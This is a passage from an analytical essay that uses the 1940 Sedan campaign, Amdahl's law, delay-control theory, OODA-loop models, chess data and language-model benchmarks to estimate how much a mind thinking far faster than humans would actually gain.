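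News travelled up the French chain of command just as slowly. Some of General Erwin Rommel's men crossed the Meuse at Houx, well north of Sedan, before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander there heard of it at seven the next morning, and the army commander above him did not grasp how serious it was until that evening. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* gives these times and also puts Lafontaine's command post about 8 kilometres behind Sedan and Huntziger's about 45. German commanders stayed close enough to the fighting to see it for themselves, which put them at greater risk. Several key German officers were killed at Sedan, while none of the four French regiments there lost its commander.

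German officers were also used to mission orders. A superior set an objective and let the officer on the spot decide how to reach it, so that officer could respond to changes without waiting for new orders. The idea went back at least to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff. At Sedan, officers sometimes went further and ignored orders. General Kleist, Guderian's immediate superior, had arranged for one massive air strike on the day of the crossing. Guderian wanted continuous smaller raids, and the air commander carried out Guderian's version, later explaining that Kleist's order had arrived too late. A few days later, Rommel switched off his radios during a night advance so that nobody could call him back. Passmore cites the historian Marco Sigg, who argues that the term for mission orders, *Auftragstaktik*, often covered plain disobedience by Guderian and Rommel.

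The Germans gained time partly because they had better communications and partly because their commanders refused to use them. This refusal worked because Guderian and Rommel judged the situation well, but a general who misjudged it would have got into trouble just as quickly.

The French historian Marc Bloch served as a staff officer in a French headquarters during the campaign and wrote *Strange Defeat* the same year. In passages that Shuster quotes, Bloch complains that the army kept meeting the enemy in unexpected places and, "with increasing frequency", in ways that the high command had not foreseen. Boyd's theory, in which late responses compound, predicts this worsening. But Bloch also believed that the whole plan was wrong, and he called the German victory "a triumph of intellect". He could not see the confusion on the German side, and he was bitter about the defeat when he wrote.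 Still, the passages suggest that the staff had misunderstood the war it was in, and carrying out the wrong plan faster would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

Georges, the front commander, was the general who came closest to being unable to think. RallyPoint's *Dark Days of Spring* describes him sitting in an armchair with his head in his hands when news of Sedan reached him in the night after the crossing. Another general had to show him on the map that his three armoured divisions were still intact. But he was in this state for less than a day, and by the next evening he was furiously asking Huntziger why one of those divisions had not attacked.

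His mistakes about the enemy's direction did more harm. He first assumed that the Germans would turn south-east, behind the fortified Maginot Line on the German border, and placed his reserves accordingly. When he saw the danger on the other flank, he formed a new force to close the gap, but its troops could not assemble in time. One of its units, the 2nd Armoured Division, had begun 14 May with orders to go to Belgium, and Weapons and Warfare records that a new order cancelled these before its tanks had set off. This comes close to Boyd's picture of a commander whose orders are sensible but keep addressing a situation that has already changed.

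### The missing reserve

Shuster thinks that the Allies had lost much of the campaign before it began. The supreme commander, General Maurice Gamelin, had kept the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, where it could have moved to almost any part of the front. But he worried that Germany had more divisions and wanted to add the Belgian and Dutch armies to his line, so in March 1940 he assigned the Seventh Army to advance to Breda in the Netherlands. That put some of his best mobile troops about 240 kilometres from Sedan to gain the help of ten Dutch divisions, which the Germans quickly overwhelmed. Georges objected that the main attack might come in the centre, but Gamelin overruled him and made no alternative plan.

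In Robinson's account, Gamelin told the war minister, Édouard Daladier, on 15 May that German tanks had broken through. Daladier told him to counterattack at once, as in 1918, but Gamelin answered that he did not have the reserves. He understood the situation and knew the standard remedy, but deciding faster would not have put an army where he needed one.

The lack of a French reserve is the best rival to the tempo explanation, although it does not explain all four days. On the afternoon of 14 May, Flavigny had about 300 tanks within reach of a bridgehead that one infantry regiment was protecting. Robinson argues that the French had too few troops around Sedan to contain the breakthrough and attack it at the same time, which is true if the doctrine required both. But an attack alone might have been enough that afternoon, because it would have hit the supply columns of a division that had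 already run out of fuel. The missing reserve became decisive a day later, when the French front along the Meuse had collapsed over more than 100 kilometres.

In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May attributes the Allied defeat partly to slow reactions. He rejects three familiar explanations: overwhelming German strength, bad Allied leadership and a French public without the will to fight. In a passage quoted on the book-review site BrothersJudd, he writes that Hitler and his generals saw a weakness in Allied "habits and routines that made their reaction times slow", and built their plan around it. The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a review of the book, adds that false alarms over the previous winter had let German intelligence watch how the Allies responded. French intelligence had collected many reports of German troops gathering opposite the Ardennes,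 but no one had the job of putting them together.

If May is right, the campaign is better evidence for Boyd's later theory, that better orientation wins, than Korea was for his earlier one. The Germans formed their view of the French command system before the fight, staked the campaign on it and were right. Their advantage was unusual because they knew where they would attack and had months to prepare. They did much of the thinking behind their quick moves before the invasion began.

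### Weak troops, aircraft and luck

The two French divisions around Sedan, the 55th and the 71st, consisted mostly of older reservists. The 55th had little time for combat training because the army had put it to construction work. One lieutenant spent 15 days under arrest for ordering practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry. The army had also shuffled units so often that, of nine companies in position on 10 May, only a few had held their posts for even several days. Such troops might well have broken under heavy bombing even against a much slower enemy. Robinson and Passmore both warn against judging the rest of the French army by them.

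Air power is a rival explanation for the French defeat, but it is hard to separate from decision speed because some of its effect was to slow the French. Guderian had fewer guns than the defenders, and his artillery was short of shells. Nearly 1,500 aircraft made up for this by disrupting the telephone network and demoralising the French gunners. On 14 May the Allies tried to bomb the German bridges, and at least 30 of the 71 British bombers that attacked that afternoon did not return. The Germans had this advantage because of the number and location of their aircraft, and did not need to decide faster than the French to have it, but it slowed every French decision that depended on a telephone.

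Luck played a larger part than either side later liked to admit. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, argues that the German victory was not inevitable and depended on how each side carried out its plans amid friction and the fog of war. A German traffic jam stretched nearly 250 kilometres through the Ardennes and made one division late to the Meuse. The Allies were looking elsewhere and did little to exploit the delay. Had Rubarth's eleven men failed, or had Flavigny kept his nerve for another hour, historians might now cite Sedan as a warning against attacking too fast.

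Frieser also denies that the Germans were applying a doctrine called blitzkrieg, or lightning war. German staff officers hardly used the word. Most of them expected another long war of attrition, and the quick victory astonished them, so the label became popular afterwards as an explanation. Richardson's US Army study, *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940* (Fall Gelb was the German code name for the plan), similarly concludes that the campaign was not a major breakthrough in how campaigns are run. Passmore describes a wider shift in historians' emphasis from armour to the skill of German infantry, and cites two books by Robert Doughty, from 1985 and 1990, as examples.

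The case for calling the 1940 campaign a blitzkrieg also has some merit. HistoryNet's reviewer says that Frieser's account of a fast surprise campaign, which bewildered whatever it did not destroy, sounds rather like blitzkrieg. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* would keep the term partly because Nazi propaganda used it, and quotes Frieser's definition, in which speed and surprise confuse the enemy so that tanks can break through and encircle him. The Germans seem to have had no general theory of winning by paralysis, but to have had a plan for 1940 that depended on the French reacting slowly. Confusing the Allied armies was a means of encircling them, and the encirclement destroyed them.

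### Where the French did not break

On 14 and 15 May, while Sedan was falling, General Hoepner sent two panzer divisions against the French First Army at Gembloux in central Belgium. French artillery broke up the attack, and Hoepner would have done better to wait for two infantry divisions that were on their way. The historian Jeffery Gunsburg, whom Robinson quotes, calls the battle "a legitimate test" of whether the French army could withstand blitzkrieg tactics. The French used the methodical doctrine that had served them so badly at Sedan, but here they had good troops in a strong position, and the attack came where they had planned for it. The victory did the French little good, because the breakthrough at Sedan was about to leave the First Army surrounded.

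The fighting for Stonne, a village on high ground south of Sedan, shows that French units could also react quickly. The village changed hands seventeen times between 15 and 17 May. On the first morning German troops took it at 8.00, 9.30 and 10.45, and the French had it back by 9.00, 10.30 and 12.00. One French heavy tank survived 140 hits and knocked out 13 German tanks. The companies fighting there could see the enemy and did not have to ask an army commander for permission. The slowness therefore lay in the French chain of command, and not all French soldiers and junior officers shared it. However, the village had lost most of its importance, since Guderian was already driving west.

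In June the French changed their methods. General Weygand, who had replaced Gamelin, had the army turn villages into strongpoints that could fight in every direction. Their garrisons did not need new orders each time tanks passed. On 5 June Hoepner's corps attacked a division using these tactics and lost 80 of the 500 armoured vehicles in its first wave. Robinson quotes the historian Martin Alexander, who compares the French army to a boxer who sways after a heavy punch, then clears his head and fights on.

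By then it was too late. Germany had 142 divisions, and the French and British had 64 between them. French corps commanders were also still overwhelmed and left their divisions to fight separate battles. Weygand's headquarters later moved to a castle with a single telephone, and the operator went to lunch from noon until two. But the divisions held together far better than the theory of paralysis would predict after such a defeat, which shows that subordinates can still know what to do when the top of an organisation is too slow.

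### The German brakes

German generals were more effective than the French at stopping German tanks. The high command worried about the long open flank behind Guderian and wanted the infantry to catch up. On 17 May Kleist ordered him to halt. Guderian offered his resignation, and a more senior general settled the quarrel the same day by allowing him a "reconnaissance in force", which he treated as permission to keep advancing. His speed looked reckless to his superiors, who had good reason to worry because they could not know that Flavigny had scattered his tanks.

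The second halt lasted longer. On 24 May Hitler stopped the tanks short of Dunkirk, the last port through which the trapped armies could escape, and did not release them for two days, for reasons historians still dispute. The Allies used the time to strengthen the defences around the port, and ships eventually evacuated about 338,000 soldiers, many of them French. The British navy and air force also contributed greatly to the escape, so it is not a clean test of what happens when pressure stops. But the beaten and confused armies recovered quickly enough to use the pause, and they could not have organised a defended perimeter and a mass evacuation if their commanders had lost the power to act.

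### How much tempo explains

Tempo explains one part of the French defeat better than it explains the whole. The Germans broke through at Sedan mostly because the 55th Division was weak and came under air attack. The French failed to close the breach on 13 and 14 May, when they still had the forces to try, because their commanders were slow and frightened. Gamelin's plan made that failure fatal, because it had sent the reserve to the Netherlands and put the best armies where the Germans could surround them. Even Shuster, who puts the plan first, agrees that the pace of the German attack kept the Allies from coordinating a response. Robinson also accepts that tempo was critical at Sedan and that some French units were paralysed, but he objects to treating this as the only explanation.

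The campaign therefore supports a version of Boyd's claim, that a faster side can leave an opponent issuing orders that no longer fit the situation, at least for a few days and against an army that depends on orders from above. The defeat became permanent because those days were enough for the Germans to reach open country behind the Allied armies. Similar German haste gained nothing at Gembloux, where the French had prepared for the attack that came.

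The German advantage came from how quickly information reached someone who could act on it, and from whether that person felt free to act. None of it came from having more subjective thinking time, since Guderian and Lafontaine both thought at human speed. Lafontaine had a plan for his counterattack by 8 p.m. on 13 May, an hour after he received the troops. At 10,000 times human speed he could have had the plan almost at once, but he would still have spent the night on crowded roads, looking for a general to approve it.

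## How much a loop gains when only its thinking is accelerated

If Lafontaine had planned instantly, he would have saved only one of the nine or ten hours he took to order his counterattack, so the whole process would have been about 1.1 times as fast. The same arithmetic applies whenever only some of the steps in a process speed up. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a job that they can share.

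### When the steps follow one another

Let s be the fraction of a cycle that is not thinking, such as driving, loading and waiting for reports. Thinking takes up the remaining 1 − s. If thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, a cycle that used to last one unit of time now lasts s + (1 − s)/k, so it speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. The factor gets closer to 1/s but can never exceed it.

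The army division in Storr's objection to Boyd needed 12 hours to plan and 24 to execute, so s is two-thirds and faster planning can speed up the cycle by at most a factor of 1.5. If planning becomes 10,000 times faster, it takes about four seconds, and the cycle falls from 36 hours to just over 24. Planning only ten times faster achieves most of this gain, cutting the cycle to 25.2 hours. At 50 times, the speed in *AI 2027*, the cycle takes 24 hours and 14 minutes, so going from 50 to 10,000 times saves only about 14 minutes.

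Storr's 12 hours is a plausible planning time. In an experiment reported in *Sensemaking in the Fog of War*, Jensen and Brehmer (2005) gave each of 16 teams of Swedish army captains six hours to write part of an order for a brigade, which is smaller than a division. The experimenters chose that limit, so it doesn't show how long planning has to take, but they evidently thought it was reasonable for the job.

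A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster speeds up a decision cycle by close to that factor only if the cycle consists almost entirely of thought. If steps other than thinking take up 1 per cent of the cycle's original time, the cycle runs about 99 times faster. If they take up one ten-thousandth, it runs about 5,000 times faster, which is half the full gain.

Waiting for information can be as stubborn as moving troops. Lu, Ma and Wang (2022), in *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, write the shortest possible time for one OODA loop as a sum:

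4/λ_T + 1/λ_C2 + 1/λ_d + 1/λ_f

λ_T is the rate of passing information around, λ_C2 the rate of making decisions, λ_d the rate of deploying forces and λ_f the rate of fighting. An infinitely fast decision-maker removes only the λ_C2 term. The information term counts four times because each of the loop's four steps has to wait for data. If every wait lasts half an hour, the four waits add up to two hours per cycle, however fast anyone thinks. Lu and his co-authors also simulated a tank battle, but this doesn't test the formula, because they set the times for judging and deciding by hand and gave longer ones to the side with fewer tanks.

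### When planning overlaps execution

Armies overlap these steps, as Storr pointed out. A division's staff can plan the next operation while its troops carry out the current one. Planning takes 12 hours and execution takes 24, so the division can start a new operation every 24 hours. This overlap gains the whole factor of 1.5 without anyone thinking faster. A machine planner would then add nothing to the division's action rate, because execution is the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step.

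A loop gains much more when thinking is the bottleneck. If planning took 24 hours and execution took one, a fast enough planner could raise the rate from one operation a day to one an hour. Execution would then be the bottleneck, and faster planning would not raise the rate any further.

A faster planner also lets the division act on newer information. A plan that took 12 hours to write relies partly on information that is 12 hours old when the troops set off. A machine that needs four seconds can wait until the last moment and use the latest reports. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes this problem of assessments going stale before anyone can act on them, and proposes that people set the aims and limits while machines run the cycle. But the troops would still need 24 hours to move, and the situation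 would keep changing during that time.

### Brehmer's loop

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer included such delays in his dynamic OODA loop, or DOODA loop. In this model, a headquarters collects information, makes sense of it, plans and issues orders. The orders lead to military activity, and news of its effects comes back to the headquarters. Units take time to start moving, their actions take time to have an effect, and reports take time to return. A commander who forgets this may conclude that an order has failed when it has not yet had time to work, and send a second order that makes things worse.

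Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, accept Boyd's loop as a theory of winning and losing. But they think it describes a headquarters poorly, because it omits planning, delays and any rule for when to stop, and so makes speed look like the aim. Swedish writers on emergencies still use Brehmer's version of the loop. Uhr, Frisell and Rotter (2025), in *Crisis Leadership Fundamentals*, connect it with planning based on assumptions about what will happen next, which is the natural way to compensate for an unavoidable delay.

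### How slow is too slow

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems steady, gives a more exact account of what delay costs. Suppose that a disturbance of size x grows at rate a, so that left alone it multiplies by about 2.72 in a time of 1/a. Someone pushes back in proportion to its size, but can act only on the size it had a time τ ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − c·x(t − τ)

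Here c is the strength of the correction. It has to be greater than a, or the disturbance outgrows the correction. But if c is too large, the correction keeps pushing after the disturbance has gone and drives the system the other way, and each swing is bigger than the last.

At the ceiling the swings neither grow nor die away. If they have frequency ω, substituting a steady oscillation into the equation gives c·cos(ωτ) = a and c·sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing one by the other gives

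tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

The left-hand side is greater than 1 for every angle between zero and a quarter-turn, so a solution in that range exists only if aτ is less than 1. As aτ rises to 1, the upper limit on correction strength falls to the lower limit, and beyond that no strength works. Proportional correction can therefore hold the disturbance only if the delay is shorter than 1/a, or about 1.44 times the disturbance's doubling time.

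If the division's response has no effect until the full cycle is over, the delay is 36 hours with human planners and 24 hours with the machine planner.

| Disturbance doubles every | aτ at 36 hours | aτ at 24 hours | Effect of the faster planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.15 | 0.10 | Both can hold it |
| Day | 1.04 | 0.69 | Only the faster one can hold it |
| Hour | 25 | 17 | Neither can hold it |

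A gain of only 1.5 times can thus decide the outcome, but only for disturbances that double in 17 to 25 hours. The division's trucks are too slow to contain anything faster, and people can already contain anything slower. The machine planner still has some advantage with these slower disturbances, because a shorter delay allows a stronger correction and keeps the problem smaller.

In software, thinking can account for almost all of the delay, and disturbances can grow much faster. The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm in 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, so a proportional response would have had about 12 seconds to act. No team of people can diagnose and stop a new worm in that time, so in cases like this a much faster mind might do something that people cannot do at all.

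Better methods of correction relax the limit somewhat. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that for a system with one such growth rate, the limit for linear controllers with fixed settings is 2/a. These controllers can use the history of the disturbance as well as its latest size, but each must work for every delay from zero up to the limit. A controller designed for an exactly known delay can in theory exceed this limit by predicting the disturbance's current size from old data, but its errors grow along with the disturbance. If aτ is 3, an error in the old measurement is about 20 times larger by the time the correction arrives.

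One example is balancing a stick on one's hand. For a weight on top of a light rod of length l, *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the longest tolerable delay as √(2l/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, if the person responds to both the rod's angle and how fast it is falling. For a one-metre rod this is 0.45 seconds, well above the roughly 0.2 seconds people take to respond to something they see. For a ten-centimetre rod it is 0.14 seconds, so a person can't keep it up by reaction alone, but a faster machine can. With the one-metre rod, the machine's only advantage over a person would be less wobble.

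A headquarters can pass a similar threshold in its workload. If ten problems an hour need a decision and the staff can handle nine, the backlog grows by one every hour, and late decisions create more problems. A staff that can handle twelve keeps up. A staff that could handle 100,000 would make little difference to the backlog, though each answer would come sooner.

None of this describes an intelligent opponent very well. An enemy changes its behaviour in response to the correction, and usually runs short of fuel or soldiers too soon to keep doubling for long. The correction is also limited, because a division cannot send more troops than it has. A disturbance that starts out large enough may therefore be unstoppable, however quickly the division responds.

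### Two loops in combat

Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have tried to include the opponent by joining two older sets of equations. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the first set in 1916. In it, each side loses soldiers at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers multiplied by the enemy's effectiveness. Numbers matter a lot in these equations because a larger force does more damage and also has more soldiers left to fight. A force half the size of its enemy needs four times the effectiveness to fight it to a draw.

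The second set comes from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto and describes oscillators that pull one another into step. In *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023), each oscillator represents a decision-maker going round an OODA loop.

| Quantity | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|
| Phase, θ | How far round the loop a decision-maker has got |
| Natural frequency, ω | How fast the decision-maker would go round alone |
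| Internal coupling, σ | How strongly colleagues adjust to each other |
| Cross-coupling, ζ | How strongly they adjust to the enemy |
| Frustration, φ | How far ahead of the enemy they try to stay |
| Order parameter, O | How well a side keeps in step, from 0 to 1 |
| Phase difference, Δ | One side's average lead over the other |
| Physical effectiveness, κ | How much damage its weapons can do |

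A side's effectiveness in Lanchester's equations then becomes κ × O × (1 + sin Δ)/2. When the sides are level, sin Δ is zero and each fights at half its potential. A side that is a quarter of a cycle ahead fights at full strength, if its members are in step, and its enemy does no damage. A larger lead helps less, and a lead of half a cycle gives no advantage. Ahern and colleagues chose this formula, so they assumed the benefit of being ahead rather than discovering it.

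The simulations show how that benefit might interact with other factors, such as the size of the lead each side aims for. In one of them, two forces of 2,100 had equal weapons. Blue's 21 decision-makers formed a hierarchy, while Red's 21 formed a random network and were about 10 per cent faster on average. Blue won when it aimed for a lead of an eighth of a cycle and Red aimed for a twelfth. When both aimed for a quarter, the lead passed back and forth, but Red won because its faster decisions had put it ahead at the start and the early losses weakened Blue for the rest of the battle.

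A lead in speed also helps a side less if it neglects its own organisation to get it. In a version of the model where losses made Red concentrate harder on Blue, Red's decision-makers fell out of step with each other and its effectiveness collapsed. A side whose members attend too closely to each other, however, responds poorly to the enemy. Firepower can outweigh both speed and coordination. Ahern and colleagues found that a force that could keep increasing its firepower would eventually beat any agile opponent.

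McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*, used similar equations in which each side can also replace its losses. Blue could survive with weaker striking power than Red if it made decisions faster and tried to stay ahead. But Blue also replaced its losses slightly faster, and Red was not trying to get ahead at all. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral group and found that it could get ahead of Blue if Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red.

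How the lead changes over time matters most for the argument about machines. If each side is well in step, its rate of change is approximately

dΔ/dt = μ + S·cos Δ − C·sin Δ

A steady lead is possible only if μ² is no greater than S² + C², where μ is the difference between the two sides' average decision speeds, and S and C depend on how closely the sides follow each other and how far ahead they try to be. If the difference in speed is larger, the faster side repeatedly laps the slower one, and its advantage comes and goes.

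The equations may be useful for two headquarters of roughly similar speed, but they are no guide to extreme speed ratios. They measure the lead as an angle, so a side that has completed a hundred extra loops counts as level with its opponent. Taken literally, they wrongly imply that a side thinking 10,000 times faster would gain almost nothing from its speed, because the moments when it was ahead and behind would cancel out. In the chess example, however, making two moves for each of the opponent's does lasting damage.

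There is also no evidence that the models are accurate for similar speeds. All three papers use invented scenarios, and none tests its model against a real battle. McLennan-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that validation "is a challenge". Other researchers have fitted Lanchester's equations to historical battles, but they combine command, weapons and everything else into a single number for effectiveness, so their results don't show what decision speed contributed.

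### What the arithmetic leaves out

Amdahl's law can be used to calculate how often a side can act, but it doesn't account for how good each action is. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine planner can do 12 hours of human thinking in about four seconds, but it can also keep thinking. One minute of clock time gives it about a week of subjective thinking time, and the division's cycle is still only 24 hours and one minute. If it uses the full 12 hours, it has nearly 14 years. The cycle is then no shorter than before, but the plan may be much better.

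A better plan could also shorten execution. The limit of 1.5 holds only if execution takes 24 hours whatever the plan. If the planner finds a route or a way of dividing the force that takes 12 hours, the cycle falls to 12 hours and the gain doubles to 3. It might also find an objective that makes the longer march unnecessary. How much a fast mind could improve the plan depends on how quickly extra thought stops improving a decision.

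## What extra thinking time is worth

A planner that cannot make its trucks go faster can still think while they are on the road. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what such waits would be like for a mind as fast as the AI-risk argument assumes.

### A mind at 10,000 times human speed

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware (quoted in Milan 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). The emulation is a computer model of one person's brain that thinks as the person would. At 10,000 times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

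To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the outside world would seem very slow. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to that mind. Handling physical objects would still be a poor use of its time, and Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to this part of Bostrom's book, also suggests that the mind could have a tiny body, since small limbs can move faster than large ones.

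Digital objects have delays too. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world through optical fibre, so a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would seem to wait about 33 minutes for a reply from there. A web page that loads in one second would seem to take 2.8 hours. A fast mind would have good reason to run copies of itself close to the systems it deals with.

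In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes what a society of brain emulations, or ems, might look like. He calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em and one that runs at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em, and he expects hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains his reasoning. An em that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory, because it still has only one brain to store.

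One kilo-em is slightly cheaper than a thousand ems at human speed, since the thousand need a thousand sets of memory. Both do the same total amount of thinking, and either can handle a thousand separate questions. The kilo-em is much better for a long argument in which every step depends on the one before, because the thousand ems would have to wait for one of them to finish each step at human speed.

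### How fast current systems run

Current AI systems are not brain emulations, and running them faster raises the cost of the text they generate. A chip can generate text for many users at once. If it serves fewer users, each gets an answer sooner, but the chip produces less text in total. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 40 tokens a second at its standard speed. Its fast mode cost six times as much per token and at first produced more than 100 tokens a second, though this later fell to about 70.

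The premium has since shrunk. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $40 per million output tokens for up to 2.5 times the standard speed, with a guaranteed minimum of about 80 tokens a second. The standard price was $20 in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Under Hanson's rule, the faster mode would cost the same per token as the standard one.

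Specialized chips can run language models much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. This mode runs on Cerebras chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer to fit a large amount of very fast memory beside the processors. Taalas, another chipmaker, has built the small language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently into a chip, which produces 17,000 tokens a second for a single user.

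The last column uses the earlier estimate that 50 tokens a second is about twenty times human typing speed.

| System | Tokens a second | Multiple of human typing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 40 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode minimum | 80 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 6,800 |

The last figure is not far below 10,000, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a mind 6,800 times faster than a human. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model by current standards, and no amount of its output equals the work of a good engineer. Typing speed is also a bad measure of how fast people think, since a person who writes one sentence may have considered and dropped several others.

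The amount of thought in a token varies between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score on its tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both produced tokens at the same rate, Astra would finish in about a third of the time.

Models spend only part of their time on a task producing output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the speed gain is in output tokens per second, not in the time before the first token, when the model is reading its input. Models that operate a computer must also wait for its programs to respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations of these delays, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and did worse.

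OpenAI's researchers had often started a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day. That is useful, but a 14-fold gain in speed would allow considerably more rounds if thinking were the only delay.

A fairer conversion would divide the time a competent person needs for a particular job by the time a machine needs to do it equally well. If a lawyer checks a contract in eight hours and a machine does it as well in ten minutes, the ratio is 48. The same machine would have different ratios for other jobs, including checking other kinds of contracts.

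### Chess with more time and less

Chess has the best measurements of what thinking time is worth, because its rating system puts players of every strength on one scale. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

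In the early 1980s Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested versions of their chess machine, Belle, that differed only in how many half-moves ahead they looked (a half-move is one move by one player). Looking five half-moves ahead instead of four raised Belle's rating from 1235 to 1570, but looking nine ahead instead of eight raised it only from 2208 to 2328. If each extra half-move multiplied the work by about six, which is typical for programs of this type, it required about 2.6 doublings of search time, and the gain per doubling fell from about 130 points to 46. Today's best programs gain even less from a doubling when they play each other, because they rarely make a losing mistake and most of their games are draws.

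Among people, the closest thing to a contest at unequal speeds is a chess exhibition in which one player takes on several strong opponents at once. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied such matches by Garry Kasparov, then world champion, who usually faced between four and eight masters. He had a fraction of his opponents' time for each move but played only about 100 rating points below his tournament strength. If he had a sixth of their time, each halving of thinking time lowered his performance by roughly 40 points.

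Gobet and Simon concluded that grandmasters rely much more on recognising familiar patterns than on looking ahead. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) disputed this after using a computer to look for errors in grandmaster games. Grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes when they averaged under 30 seconds a move than when they averaged about three minutes. Looking ahead clearly matters, though Kasparov's results suggest that a very strong player can play well with much less of it.

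Bruce Burns (2004) found that results in blitz chess, which allows less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. Both players in a blitz game are short of time, so everyone could play much worse and the ranking would still stay nearly the same. The finding therefore does not show that time hardly matters, though it is sometimes taken to.

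A speed advantage of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. At 40 points each, they would be worth around 530 points, for an expected score of about 95 per cent. That is roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a good club player, so the faster side would win nearly every game. But a slower player who was 600 points stronger at equal speed would still be the favourite. The estimate is generous in assuming that the thirteenth doubling is worth as much as the first, since Belle's results suggest that later doublings are worth less. If each extra half-move takes six times as much searching as the one before, 10,000 times more searching adds only about five half-moves of depth.

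In another respect, the estimate may be too low, because it treats extra time as a longer look at the same position by a player who learns nothing from it. A mind with 27 subjective years in a day could spend some of them studying the opponent's past games or writing a chess program, and might become a much stronger player. Nobody has measured how large this improvement would be, and chess is probably a poor test of it, since good programs already play close to perfectly.

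### Language models with longer to answer

Language models also improve when they can reason for longer before answering, and again each further gain takes more reasoning than the last. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 worked examples, then made it keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning whenever it was about to finish. The model often went back and corrected a mistake, and its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The improvement levelled off after the word had been added about six times, when the model tended to repeat itself.

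Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models made more errors the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added. One described a person who has an apple and an orange, mentioned a 61 per cent probability about the variety of apple, and asked how many fruits there were. When they reasoned for longer, some models came up with more ways to use the irrelevant number in their answers.

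These tasks were deliberately awkward for the models of 2025. On ordinary work in 2026, more effort has usually improved results. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at settings from low effort to maximum, which raised the average cost of a task from $0.82 to $3.26, and each setting achieved the best score available at its cost. On a test of office work, however, Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on a rating like those used in chess. Astra took only 24 turns per task, against Sol's 45, so it may have been stopping too early.

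AI agents that work faster than people can lead when time is short but fall behind when both have longer. In *RE-Bench*, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning research. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

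The humans learned more from each failed experiment, while the agents gained less from additional attempts. Both sides could run experiments throughout, so the results don't isolate the value of thinking time. The agents are also two years out of date, and current systems can work productively for far longer, so the point at which humans catch up must have moved. Still, the experiment shows that a side can be ten times faster and fall behind if it uses the time poorly.

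### What thought can settle by itself

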